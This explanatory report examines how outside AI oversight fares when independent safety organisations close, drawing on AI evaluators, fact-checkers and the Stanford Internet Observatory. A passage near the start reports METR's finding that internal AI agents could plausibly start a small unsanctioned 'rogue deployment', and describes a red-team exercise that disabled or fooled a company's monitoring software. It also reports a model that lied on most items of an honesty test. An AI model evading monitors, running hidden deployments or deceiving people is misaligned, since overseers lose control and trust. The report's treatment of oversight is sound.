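# What happens to AI oversight when independent safety organisations close

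## Who oversees AI from outside, and how such organisations end

Outside oversight of AI is the scrutiny of AI companies by people who do not work for them. Government bodies do part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, have tested new models before release. Small independent organisations do much of the rest, and many are charities that depend on grants. Like any small charity, they can close because a funder changes its priorities, a founder leaves, or a host university withdraws its support. AI companies keep releasing models after such a closure, so it matters whether anyone else takes over the work.

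Three kinds of organisation oversee AI from outside. A third-party evaluator tests a company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An auditor checks whether a company follows stated rules or its own safety commitments. An incident tracker records harms and near misses.

In practice, the line between evaluating and auditing is blurry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or the company running it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as doing both, using deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues judged that nobody was yet auditing in this full sense in December 2025, but they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk report as an early example at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

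### METR, The Midas Project and the AI Incident Database

The reviewer in that case was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, are on track to lose control of them. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public facts about how they use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the team concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not, in METR's judgement, have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating. For the same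 project a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. (Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.)

A current example of an auditor is harder to find. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as a nonprofit think tank. AVERI works to make audits effective and universal but does not perform them. Compulsory audits are only beginning to appear in legislation.

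The charity closest to being an auditor is probably The Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares what AI companies do with what they have promised in writing and publishes the results on a dashboard called Watchtower. One entry concerns xAI, which in August 2025 adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not cover coding models. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation, covered by Fortune (2026), had legal weight because a California law, SB 53, had just made such frameworks binding. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.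 The Midas Project is an auditor only in a broad sense, because it also campaigns and works mostly from public documents and companies' answers to its questions. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records would be much better placed to settle the dispute.

The AI Incident Database, maintained by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, is an open-source catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It held more than 1,200 incidents by November 2025, including deepfake investment scams, data leaks and crashes of cars on autopilot, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025), a university guide. Anyone can submit a report, and researchers can download the data. Human editors decide what counts as an incident, using guidelines they have developed over years. Brundage and colleagues checked the 300 most recent incidents for risks missing from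 their own list of what audits should cover.

### What an overseer needs in order to work

Oversight capacity is what outside scrutiny needs to work. It has five parts: skilled people, access to models and staff, records and tools, public standing, and regular output. It helps to consider them separately because an organisation's closure affects them very differently.

Staff are the first concern when a safety organisation closes, because few people can do the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Even repeating a company's test takes someone who understands the model, someone who can handle the statistics, and a specialist in the relevant danger, such as a biologist for biological weapons. METR lists 25 technical staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has said that hiring is the main constraint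 on its work, partly because it has to raise money to compete with what AI companies pay. Much of what such people know is tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and often cannot. A written procedure can list the tests a successor should run, but it is less help in noticing that a model has cheated on one of them.

An evaluator's access depends on its relationship with an AI company, and the company can end that access. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access in late 2025, and that evaluations typically ran under confidential, custom contracts. A few organisations have since gained much deeper access. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to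 Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to host six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and staff of another evaluator for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Companies grant this kind of access to particular teams they trust, so a closed organisation's successor would presumably have to negotiate from the beginning.

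Deep access also affects what an evaluator can leave on the public record. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If METR closed, readers would still have the conclusions, but the redacted evidence would remain with Anthropic and with people who saw it, who presumably may not discuss it.

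Records and tools are the easiest things for a closing safety organisation to pass on. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, as open source, and at least one government unit already uses it. A copy of the AI Incident Database would fit on a laptop. But tests go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. If nobody renews a set of tests, it will eventually stop distinguishing between strong models.

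People believe a safety organisation's results because of its public standing. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free model time that the companies supply. Apollo Research treated the right to publicly describe the limits on its work as an essential condition of its OpenAI pilot. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points to the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators take payment from the companies they evaluate or sell them services. Such arrangements take years to earn trust. A successor can buy or inherit an organisation's name, but readers will judge for themselves whether the new staff deserve its reputation.

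When an oversight organisation closes, its regular output also ends, and this loss is easy to overlook. Companies change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. AI Lab Watch, a site Zach Stein-Perlman built alone to score AI companies on their safety practices, is a small example of what happens when updates stop. According to a notice on the site, he stopped maintaining it in September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. The percentage scores are still on the page, and a visitor who misses the notice could easily think they are current.

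### How a nonprofit lives on grants

A nonprofit has no shareholders to ask for more capital, and few banks will lend to an organisation whose income depends on a donor's next decision. Donors also attach conditions to what they give. General support can go to whatever the organisation needs most, including salaries and rent, but a restricted grant pays only for the purpose the donor named.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists both general support and grants for specific purposes on its *Funders* page. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and has also given it $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. The foundation's previous large general grant, of $8.5 million, came eighteen months earlier, in April 2025. Most charities in the field are far smaller than Epoch AI and get grants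 for a year or two at a time, so they spend much of each grant period applying for the next one.

Restrictions on how a charity can spend its money make its finances look healthier than they are. Suppose an evaluator spends $250,000 a month and has $3 million in the bank, of which $2 million is reserved for a dataset it hasn't started building. Its runway, the number of months it can operate on its reserves if its income stops, appears to be twelve months, but it can fund its other work for only four. Staff can work this out too, and those with the best offers elsewhere are likely to leave first, so the organisation may become unable to do its work long before it runs out of money. An orderly wind-down, the planned period in which an organisation finishes its work, pays its debts and passes on its assets, also costs money, and a board that waits for every possible grant before starting one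 may have no money left for the handover.

Some projects have no legal entity of their own and operate through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives their grants, signs their contracts and often employs their staff, usually in return for a percentage of income. This saves a new project months of paperwork, but its money and contracts belong to the sponsor. If the sponsor fails, healthy projects can fail too.

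### Four ways to end, and what the law requires

Organisations can close in several ways. Dissolution ends the legal entity and is the only one that reliably leaves a public record. An organisation can also lose its staff while its name, website and registration survive, sometimes for years. Another body may absorb it and keep only its staff or only its work. A large institution can end a single programme, and the only visible sign may be a team page that stops changing. AI Lab Watch had no legal entity and ended when its only maintainer stopped working on it.

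The American and British rules for dissolving a charity are broadly alike. A US charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code must dedicate its assets permanently to exempt purposes. When it dissolves, it pays its creditors, and whatever remains must go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use. Founders and directors may not divide it among themselves. State law adds further steps. In New York, for instance, the attorney general or a court must approve the dissolution plan of a charity with assets. Larger charities must also name the recipients of their assets in a final tax return, which helps anyone trying to trace the assets later.

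In England and Wales, the trustees also settle the debts first. They then use what is left as the charity's constitution directs, normally by giving it to a charity with the same or similar purposes, and ask the Charity Commission to remove their charity from the register. Scottish trustees need their regulator's consent before winding up a charity. In both countries, unspent restricted money usually has to go to the purpose the donor named or back to the donor, unless the donor, a regulator or a court agrees to another use.

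None of these rules obliges anyone to continue the work. Federal tax rules alone would allow an American evaluator's leftover money to go to a food bank, although its own articles or a state attorney general may require a recipient with a more similar purpose. Charity law covers property, such as the bank balance, the computers and the copyright in a set of tests. Staff are free to go where they like, and trustees cannot transfer an AI company's grant of access or a reputation for accuracy just by signing a document. The last trustees of a closed English charity generally have to keep its accounting records for six years, but they have no comparable general duty to preserve its test results.

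### Five questions to ask of a closure

Closures differ so much in size and setting that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

1. Why did the organisation or programme end?
2. How much notice did its staff, funders and users get?
3. What stopped?
4. What passed to a successor, and to whom?
5. What had no taker?

The cause of a closure is often disputed, and a shortage of money may itself result from an earlier problem. The length of notice matters because people can hand over a lot of tacit knowledge in six months but very little in a week. An archived database has survived in a much more limited sense than one with a new editor who adds to it every week, and the announcement of a handover is weak evidence that the new owner did anything with what it received.

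Work that no one takes over is not always a loss. Some projects are finished, such as a test that every new model passes. It no longer measures much, and its makers are right to retire it. Other work was poor, and an evaluator whose methods miss real dangers may do harm while it stays open, because companies can cite its approval. Similarly, Gallagher notes that if a company writes itself an undemanding safety framework, an honest auditor will find that the company complies with it. When an evaluator with poor methods closes, its skilled staff and its donors' money become available for better work.

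## Fact-checkers after First Draft's closure and Meta's withdrawal

Fact-checking is an older and much larger field than AI evaluation, and in recent years it has lost First Draft, a prominent training organisation, and part of its funding from Meta, its largest company funder. Fact-checking organisations resemble AI overseers in that they are mostly small, a majority are nonprofits, and many depend on the companies whose products they scrutinise. But fact-checkers work mainly from public material, so they can go on checking posts on Facebook, which Meta owns, whether or not the company wants them to. An AI evaluator that loses access to an unreleased model can't test it. If anything, fact-checking should survive the loss of a company's support more easily than AI evaluation would.

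### What Brown University took over from First Draft

First Draft taught journalists how to verify the photographs, videos and claims they found on social media. Nine partners formed it as a coalition in 2015. It later moved to Harvard, and in 2019 it became an independent charity that had to raise its own money, according to First Draft's *History*. By its own count it trained more than 10,000 people and worked on almost 20 elections.

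First Draft's founder and executive director, Claire Wardle, announced on 14 June 2022 that it was closing. In *Update from First Draft Executive Director Claire Wardle* (2022), she explained that the problem had changed since 2015, and that a new home at Brown University's School of Public Health offered more resources and contact with other disciplines. She did not mention a shortage of money, but she welcomed an "infusion of resources", which suggests that money played some part. It's hard to say how large. According to the Centre for Media Transition, a Sydney research centre that worked with First Draft's Australian office, First Draft stopped work the same day, so the public got no notice. Staff presumably knew earlier, since Brown opened the successor that day with First Draft's team already in place.

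First Draft's successor was the Information Futures Lab, with Wardle as co-director. The handover looked about as complete as a closing organisation could hope for, with the same leader, many of the same people and the support of a university. But the work changed. Brown University School of Public Health's *School of Public Health launches new lab to combat misinformation* (2022) gave four examples of projects already under way: a network of health communicators run with the World Health Organization, support for a vaccination campaign, research on gun-related content online, and a toolkit for publicising Covid tests. None was verification training for newsrooms or live monitoring of an election.

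Two years later, when Wardle left for Cornell University, the school's dean, Ashish Jha, listed the lab's achievements. His list in *Information Futures Lab Interim Leadership* (2024) included two classes of fellows, a review of research on countering Covid misinformation, and a project in which students looked for gaps in the information available to Rhode Islanders during a housing crisis. Some of the lab's work with immigrant communities touched on the 2024 election, but the list didn't include training for journalists. The lab is still running, and one of its six visiting fellows for 2026 is studying how journalists can use TikTok. It is also looking for money to fund its fellows more directly, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Information Futures Lab welcomes 2026 visiting fellows* (2026). Brown has continued First Draft's general work on bad information but seems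 to have dropped most of its newsroom training.

CrossCheck was First Draft's system for getting rival newsrooms to monitor and debunk false claims together. When First Draft closed, 42 newsrooms in Brazil were still using the model through a project called Comprova. CrossCheck's Australian team at first stayed at the University of Technology Sydney, according to First Draft's closing thread on Twitter. In 2023 it joined FactLab, a research centre at RMIT University in Melbourne, and RMIT presented the move as a way of keeping First Draft's work alive in the region. FactLab then "appears to have quietly shuttered" in late 2024, according to PIJI's *Fact checkers under fire* (2025), an article from an Australian group that campaigns for public interest journalism. That would be less than two years after the team joined. RMIT now has an Information Integrity Hub that does training and research,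 so some of the expertise may have stayed at the university.

First Draft's written material has survived much better. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, hosts the whole website "in perpetuity", and First Draft's *Training* still offers free courses, toolkits and recorded webinars. First Draft released most of the content under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt it with credit, so a journalism school could legally update the courses. The archived versions stop in 2022, however, before convincing AI-generated video became common.

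### How Meta's programme worked and ended

From 2016, Meta paid independent fact-checkers to rate posts on its platforms. According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, Meta sent suspicious posts to its partners, who chose which claims to check by their own editorial standards, did the reporting and rated each post. If they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified users who had shared it. The programme therefore gave partners both an income and a direct effect on what people saw.

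On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. His stated reason was that it had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). The announcement came days before Donald Trump returned to office, when Republicans were already putting pressure on misinformation researchers, and many fact-checkers saw it as a concession to the new administration. The American programme stopped in April, three months after the announcement. A small outlet could cut costs in that time but would struggle to find a new main funder.

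Meta's replacement is Community Notes, in which users write short corrections and other users vote on whether to show them. In September 2025, Meta reported that contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which it had published about 6%. A year later, Community Notes had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

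But the notes mostly appear on different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found a corrective note on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for the similar system on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that on a typical day it now labels twice as many posts as it did under the old programme. Both can be true, because users may be adding useful context to thousands of posts that no professional would have reached, while adding none to nearly all of those that AFP checked. Under the old programme a partner's rating was enough to trigger a label, so most of AFP's findings would presumably have reached Instagram users.

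Community Notes also depends on fact-checkers to some extent, because contributors often cite their articles. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, made this point in a statement covered in Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If fact-checkers close, the notes may get worse. But the Oversight Board has not assessed how well the notes work in the United States, and most of the other critics are fact-checkers who could lose contracts.

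### Counting fact-checkers

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, has kept a worldwide database of fact-checking projects since 2014. It counts projects that are publishing and records a closure when one stops posting. The total grew steadily until 2022, and openings and closures then roughly balanced for two years. By the Lab's count at the time, 17 projects opened and 19 closed in 2023, and 13 opened and 13 closed in 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) gives a peak of 464 active projects at the end of 2024, then 441 a year later and 437 on 1 June 2026. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

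There has clearly been a decline from the peak, and a fairly small one, at about 6%. Its exact size is uncertain because the Lab revises past years' totals whenever it discovers a project it had missed. A year earlier, *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) had put the total for the end of 2024 at 451. The later revision added 13 projects, which is almost half the size of the whole decline since. Comparing the old 451 with the new 437 would give a fall of only 3%. The most recent totals may also rise as the Lab finds the newest projects.

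A bigger problem is that the census counts every project equally, whatever its size. *The Washington Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025. In the census, one local newsroom that starts publishing short yes-or-no "fact briefs" offsets that loss. Some cases are hard to classify. The American broadcaster Tegna closed its central VERIFY team and sent readers to its local stations, fewer of which now take part. *The Dispatch*, a conservative site that had promised to continue fact-checking without Meta, updated its fact-check section only once between October 2025 and June 2026. Its editor, who hoped to restart the effort soon, told the Lab that other articles had included fact-checks without the label.

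### Inside the surviving organisations

The best source on what happened within organisations that stayed open is a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, an association based at the Poynter Institute in Florida. In February 2026 it surveyed the outlets that have signed its code of principles, and 141 outlets from 71 countries replied, or 77.5% of the membership.

In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), only 22.6% of respondents described their finances as sustainable. Another 67.2% called themselves vulnerable, which the network defined as still operating but with a structural weakness such as short grants or low reserves. A further 8.8% were in crisis, for example because they had trouble paying staff or might close within six months. Many also relied heavily on one funder, with 56.9% getting at least half their income from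 a single source and 34.3% getting at least three quarters. The table compares the 2025 answers with those for the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Average share of income from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of income from TikTok | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Checked claims about elections and politics | 95.6% | 87.6% |
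| Checked claims about public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Checked claims about climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| Checked claims about media reporting | 67.9% | 51.8% |
| Checked claims about technology | 58.4% | 43.1% |
| Checked historical claims | 59.9% | 40.1% |

Fewer organisations covered each subject the International Fact-Checking Network asked about, with the steepest falls in climate science and history. Outlets with less money seem to have kept covering elections and health and dropped other subjects, but the network says it is unclear whether teams were doing less of everything or had deliberately narrowed their scope.

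The 2025 averages for the eleven sources of income add up to about 128%, so they can't be shares of one total. Each average probably leaves out organisations that got nothing from that source. Ryan's 2025 census supports this reading, since it describes the earlier figure of about 45% as the average among Meta's partners only. Meta's share of income clearly fell, but 34.3% is probably too high an estimate for the whole field.

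A survey of members also misses organisations that have closed. Far more outlets cut staff than added them that year, yet the share of respondents with ten or fewer full-time employees dropped from 73.7% to 61.7%, and the share with more than 30 doubled to 15.6%. One likely explanation is that some small outlets had closed or left the network, or were too stretched to answer, in which case the survey understates the damage.

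However, 62% of organisations reported that their audiences had grown, often through short videos, and the share working with partners at least monthly rose from 35.3% to 58.4%. An outlet that checks fewer claims but reaches more people with each one may be doing as much good as before.

### Three outlets with different funders

The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center stayed open by taking on different work. Meta was its main source of income. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that reduced contracts with Meta left the center's founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, with an immediate deficit. Another organisation that Baatar leads lost its American foreign aid. To keep the center going, Baatar began working with government bodies and private companies, including a successful project with the police on online scams.

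Baatar says the centre has protected its editorial independence. The centre still counts as one active project, and its new work is worthwhile because scams do a lot of harm. But an outlet that relies on the police as a partner may find it harder to check police claims. The Mongolian case also shows that a company can weaken an overseer without closing a programme, because Meta had formally ended its partnerships only in the United States.

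Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed in 2025 after losing its income from both Meta and TikTok. FactCheck.org in Philadelphia has had an easier time. Most of its money comes from an endowment at the University of Pennsylvania, and it is asking readers for only $75,000 for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Endowments that large are rare. Full Fact, a British charity, relied more on technology companies and now reports "significant income gaps" in *Fighting misinformation* (2026), a fundraising appeal in which it has reason to stress its need.

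### ClaimReview and Google

Fact-checkers also share tools that none of them controls. ClaimReview is a standard set of tags that publishers add to a fact-check's web page to let software read the claim it examined and the verdict. Google used the tags to show verdicts in its search results, which brought readers to small outlets that few people would have searched for by name.

According to PIJI, by September 2025 Google had phased out its use of ClaimReview, told the European Union that it would not add fact-checks to search results, and let its funding deal with the Australian outlet AAP FactCheck expire. ClaimReview is an open standard (PIJI calls it a Google programme), so publishers can still add the tags and other companies can still read them. Both have less reason to do so now that the largest search engine no longer uses them.

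The tags also gave a rough measure of how much fact-checkers publish. Ryan counted about 40,500 tagged articles in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 6%, while the number of projects had fallen by only 2%. The difference is suggestive, but some decline was likely anyway because 2024 was an unusually busy year for elections around the world. The comparison will also be harder to repeat, since the count will fall even where the work continues if outlets stop tagging articles that Google no longer displays with the tags.

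### How resilient the field has been

Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, calls the losses so far "incremental" and notes that there are still more projects (437) than in 2020 (419). This is right about organisations. Many people had expected much worse after Meta's announcement, and fact-checkers still work in 116 countries.

The number of surviving organisations is a poor guide to how much fact-checking work has been lost, and probably makes the loss look smaller than it is. More than a third of surveyed outlets cut staff in a single year, and coverage narrowed in every subject. The available count of articles fell faster than the count of projects. Nobody has measured how many fewer claims fact-checkers now examine, or how many fewer people see the results, so the loss of output could be anywhere from slight to severe.

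It is also too early to say how the field will cope without Meta, because the company has ended its programme only in the United States. Nearly 160 projects, about a third of the world total, belonged to the programme in early 2025. The United States had only 65 fact-checking projects of any kind, so most of Meta's partners were in countries where the programme continued. In the survey, 56.2% of organisations were still taking part in 2025, and more than a third of those that reported Meta's share of their income got over half of it from the company.

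In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) quotes Meta as writing that after a successful test it would look at "transitioning our third-party fact checking program" there. LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking initiatives in the region, asked Meta to keep independent verification alongside the notes. Meta said that nothing would change during the test and gave no date for a decision. In the United States, according to the Buenos Aires Times, Meta shut down the fact-checking programme three weeks after testing began.

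## The Stanford Internet Observatory

First Draft moved to a university because it expected more resources there. The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), a research group that studied the abuse of social media, was part of one of the world's richest universities from the start. It still lost most of its staff and its best-known work in 2024, after a long series of lawsuits and congressional inquiries.

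### Founding and election work

The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) opened in June 2019 with three staff, under Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. *The Stanford Internet Observatory Turns Two* reports that two years later it had ten full-time employees and had worked with 76 student research assistants. It names Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and the Charles Koch Foundation, which is better known for supporting libertarian causes, among SIO's main donors. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning nonprofits, also lists a launch grant from the Hewlett Foundation and $748,437 from the National Science Foundation in 2021, part of a five-year award.

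SIO's most prominent project was the Election Integrity Partnership, which it formed with the University of Washington and two other research organisations before the 2020 election. MDWiki's *Stanford Internet Observatory* quotes the partnership's aim as "real-time information exchange" about misleading claims on how elections work. Students and analysts searched social media for such claims, traced how they spread, and reported some of the posts to the platforms, which decided what to do under their own rules. *The Long Fuse*, the partnership's own account of 2020, states that platforms acted on about 35% of the links it reported, mostly by adding labels, and that about 13% of all reported links were removed.

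The partnership also worked on the 2022 midterms. Its work had to be fast to be useful, because correcting a rumour about polling places does little good after the polls close.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and expiring contracts

Conservative groups sued SIO and its researchers three times, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. The attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana named SIO in a suit accusing the Biden administration of pressing platforms to censor conservatives, but later dropped the researchers from the case. Stamos and SIO's research manager, Renée DiResta, were also defendants in a private suit from America First Legal, run by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller. A House subcommittee led by the Republican Jim Jordan subpoenaed documents from Stanford. Its requests also covered students, and Platformer reported that the committee published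 some of their names.

Two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees, according to a Washington Post report quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024). SIO had eight people by then, so the legal fees probably exceeded its annual salaries. The lawsuits and inquiries also took up staff time, and the Post's sources said online harassment had worn down students and scholars.

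Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023, for what Stanford said were personal reasons, and stayed on as a lecturer. In June 2024 the university did not renew DiResta's contract, another employee's contract expired, and some of the remaining staff were told to look for work elsewhere. The staff presumably had some warning, since fixed contracts have end dates, but the public had very little. In the preceding weeks the partnership had added a line to its website saying it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones, and most people learned of the cuts from Platformer, less than five months before a presidential election.

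### Two accounts of the cause

Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling SIO, and inferred that the university had decided the group was more trouble than it was worth. Jordan took credit, posting "Free speech wins again!"

In a statement on its website, the Stanford Internet Observatory denied that the university had "shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure". The observatory was continuing under Jeff Hancock, a communication professor, but its founding grants would soon run out and it was looking for new money. The statement also expressed deep concern about lawsuits and investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry".

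Both accounts could be largely true. Grants that started in 2019 could easily have been due to end in 2024, although the National Science Foundation's award, if it ran its full five years, had about two left. The two sides disagree mainly about why nobody replaced the money. One explanation is that donors were frightened off. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*, an NPR story, cites the Post's reporting that SIO had struggled to raise funds in an increasingly hostile climate.

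In *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, Jackson (2024) blames the university instead. Jackson interviewed researchers and funders, who said that foundations were still willing to pay for this kind of work but risk-averse institutions were declining to raise the money. Some academics had shelved finished papers after their universities warned that they might not cover legal costs. The interviewees are anonymous, and DiResta sits on the board of the site that published the piece, though the site disclosed this and said she had no role in the article. Still, if Jackson is right, money was available and Stanford made little effort to raise it.

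Stanford has not published the fundraising records that would settle the question. The expiring grants probably explain the timing. The legal bills and political attacks seem likely to have affected how hard Stanford tried to keep the team.

### Did the work aid censorship?

SIO's critics, including former student employee Julia Steinberg, thought it should close. Steinberg wrote in The Free Press that SIO hired "a load of interns" to look for supposed misinformation, and that platforms took down posts the students had flagged. She argued that some of the suppressed views, such as the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, later turned out to be right. She also quoted a House Judiciary Committee report alleging that the partnership, by cooperating with the Department of Homeland Security, let the federal government "launder its censorship activities" through a university.

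Stamos and DiResta replied that the accusations had no merit and that the First Amendment protected their research. Their defenders add that a private group can't censor anyone in the constitutional sense, because it can only complain to a platform, which is free to ignore the complaint. By the partnership's own figures, the platforms took no action on about two thirds of the links it reported.

Both sides agree that the partnership flagged posts and was in contact with government officials, and that platforms removed some of what it flagged. The allegation that the government was using the partnership to get around the Constitution is much harder to establish. The Supreme Court didn't resolve it, ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* two weeks after the news about SIO that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Steinberg's examples also don't fit the partnership well, because it concentrated on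 claims about voting, although SIO separately tracked rumours about Covid vaccines.

The critics have a reasonable complaint about accountability. A person whose post was removed would usually not have known that a Stanford student had reported it, and would have had no way to object. Someone who gives this complaint a lot of weight may see the end of the flagging as a gain. But SIO also studied how rumours spread, which didn't require reporting anything to platforms.

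The dispute has since affected people outside Stanford. In late 2025 the State Department announced it would deny visas to foreigners who had worked in disinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation. A federal court ruled against the policy in July 2026, according to Techdirt's *trust & safety*, which strongly opposes the policy.

### What continued and what stopped

Stanford promised that, under Hancock, it would continue research on child safety, an academic journal, an annual conference and a teaching consortium. It also promised psychological research on misinformation around the 2024 election. The rapid analysis of rumours during elections stopped.

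The journal and the conference are both doing well. The Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026) published an issue with nine articles and commentaries in September. Its sister conference held its fifth meeting at Stanford in October, with more than 500 people expected (Journal of Online Trust and Safety, *Trust and Safety Research Conference 2026*, 2026). The organisers are planning another for 2027.

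The Trust & Safety Teaching Consortium's free course is still online, now on a page run from Cornell Tech in New York. Most of the slide decks listed in the consortium's *Teaching Trust and Safety* date from 2023 or early 2024, with a warning to teachers to check the dates. The slides may be outdated on fast-changing topics such as AI-generated abuse.

None of these three activities needed much of SIO's core budget. The journal had its own two-year grant from the Omidyar Network. The conference has sponsors and charges $200 to $800 a ticket, according to the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Trust and Safety Research Conference*. SIO coordinated the consortium, but volunteers from other organisations wrote "virtually all" of the material, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Free Trust and Safety Teaching Resources*. The three activities are also politically uncontroversial,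 and publishing a journal issue a month late does little harm. Election monitoring, by contrast, needs a trained team on the payroll in particular weeks, working contacts at the platforms, and an employer that will pay for lawyers.

Political risk and cost could therefore each explain Stanford's decisions about most of SIO's work, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Child safety research is the most informative exception because it needs paid specialists, as election monitoring does, but hardly any politician objects to it. Stanford's promise to keep it suggests that politics mattered, although the university's stated reason was that the continuing work matched Hancock's own research.

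However, the child safety work has changed a great deal since the promise. SIO's investigators had found child sexual abuse material on social media and in data used to train AI models. In September 2025 Stanford replaced SIO's parent, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, with a Tech Impact and Policy Center under Hancock. The highlights in Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *A Look Back at 2025* (2025) include a report on young people's wellbeing, a toolkit for schools that ban phones, and a study of Australia's minimum age for social media. These projects are worthwhile, but they need psychologists and survey researchers more than people who can trace a network of abusers. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Programs* still lists a study by SIO and the charity Thorn on AI-generated abuse imagery, but there is no obvious follow-up. As with First Draft at Brown, work on the general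 subject has continued, but most of the original expertise seems to have been lost.

### Staff and election monitoring in 2026

SIO no longer appears among Stanford's active programmes. The Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center has four active programmes, on digital literacy, young people and phones, AI in social science, and the redesign of social media. None is about elections. The university library keeps SIO's publications as a collection, so the findings remain available.

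Some former SIO colleagues still work together. Stamos and Hancock taught a course in spring 2026, according to Stanford University's *CS 152 Trust and Safety* (2026). Stamos is also writing a free textbook with Shelby Grossman, another former SIO colleague, which Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn's *Trust and Safety* describes as a work in progress. DiResta went to Georgetown University, if LittleSis' *Renee DiResta* is correct. A good deal of SIO's tacit knowledge is therefore still in use, and some of it is reaching students. But a few former colleagues in different jobs can't run a monitoring operation in the last weeks of an election campaign.

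Other groups have continued to watch American elections. Researchers at the University of Washington published rapid analyses of rumours in 2024 without Stanford. Before the 2026 midterms, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based nonprofit, examined the platforms' preparations in *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026). In Jackson and Hendrix's podcast interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), two Clemson University professors who track Russian influence campaigns discuss what they saw during the midterms.

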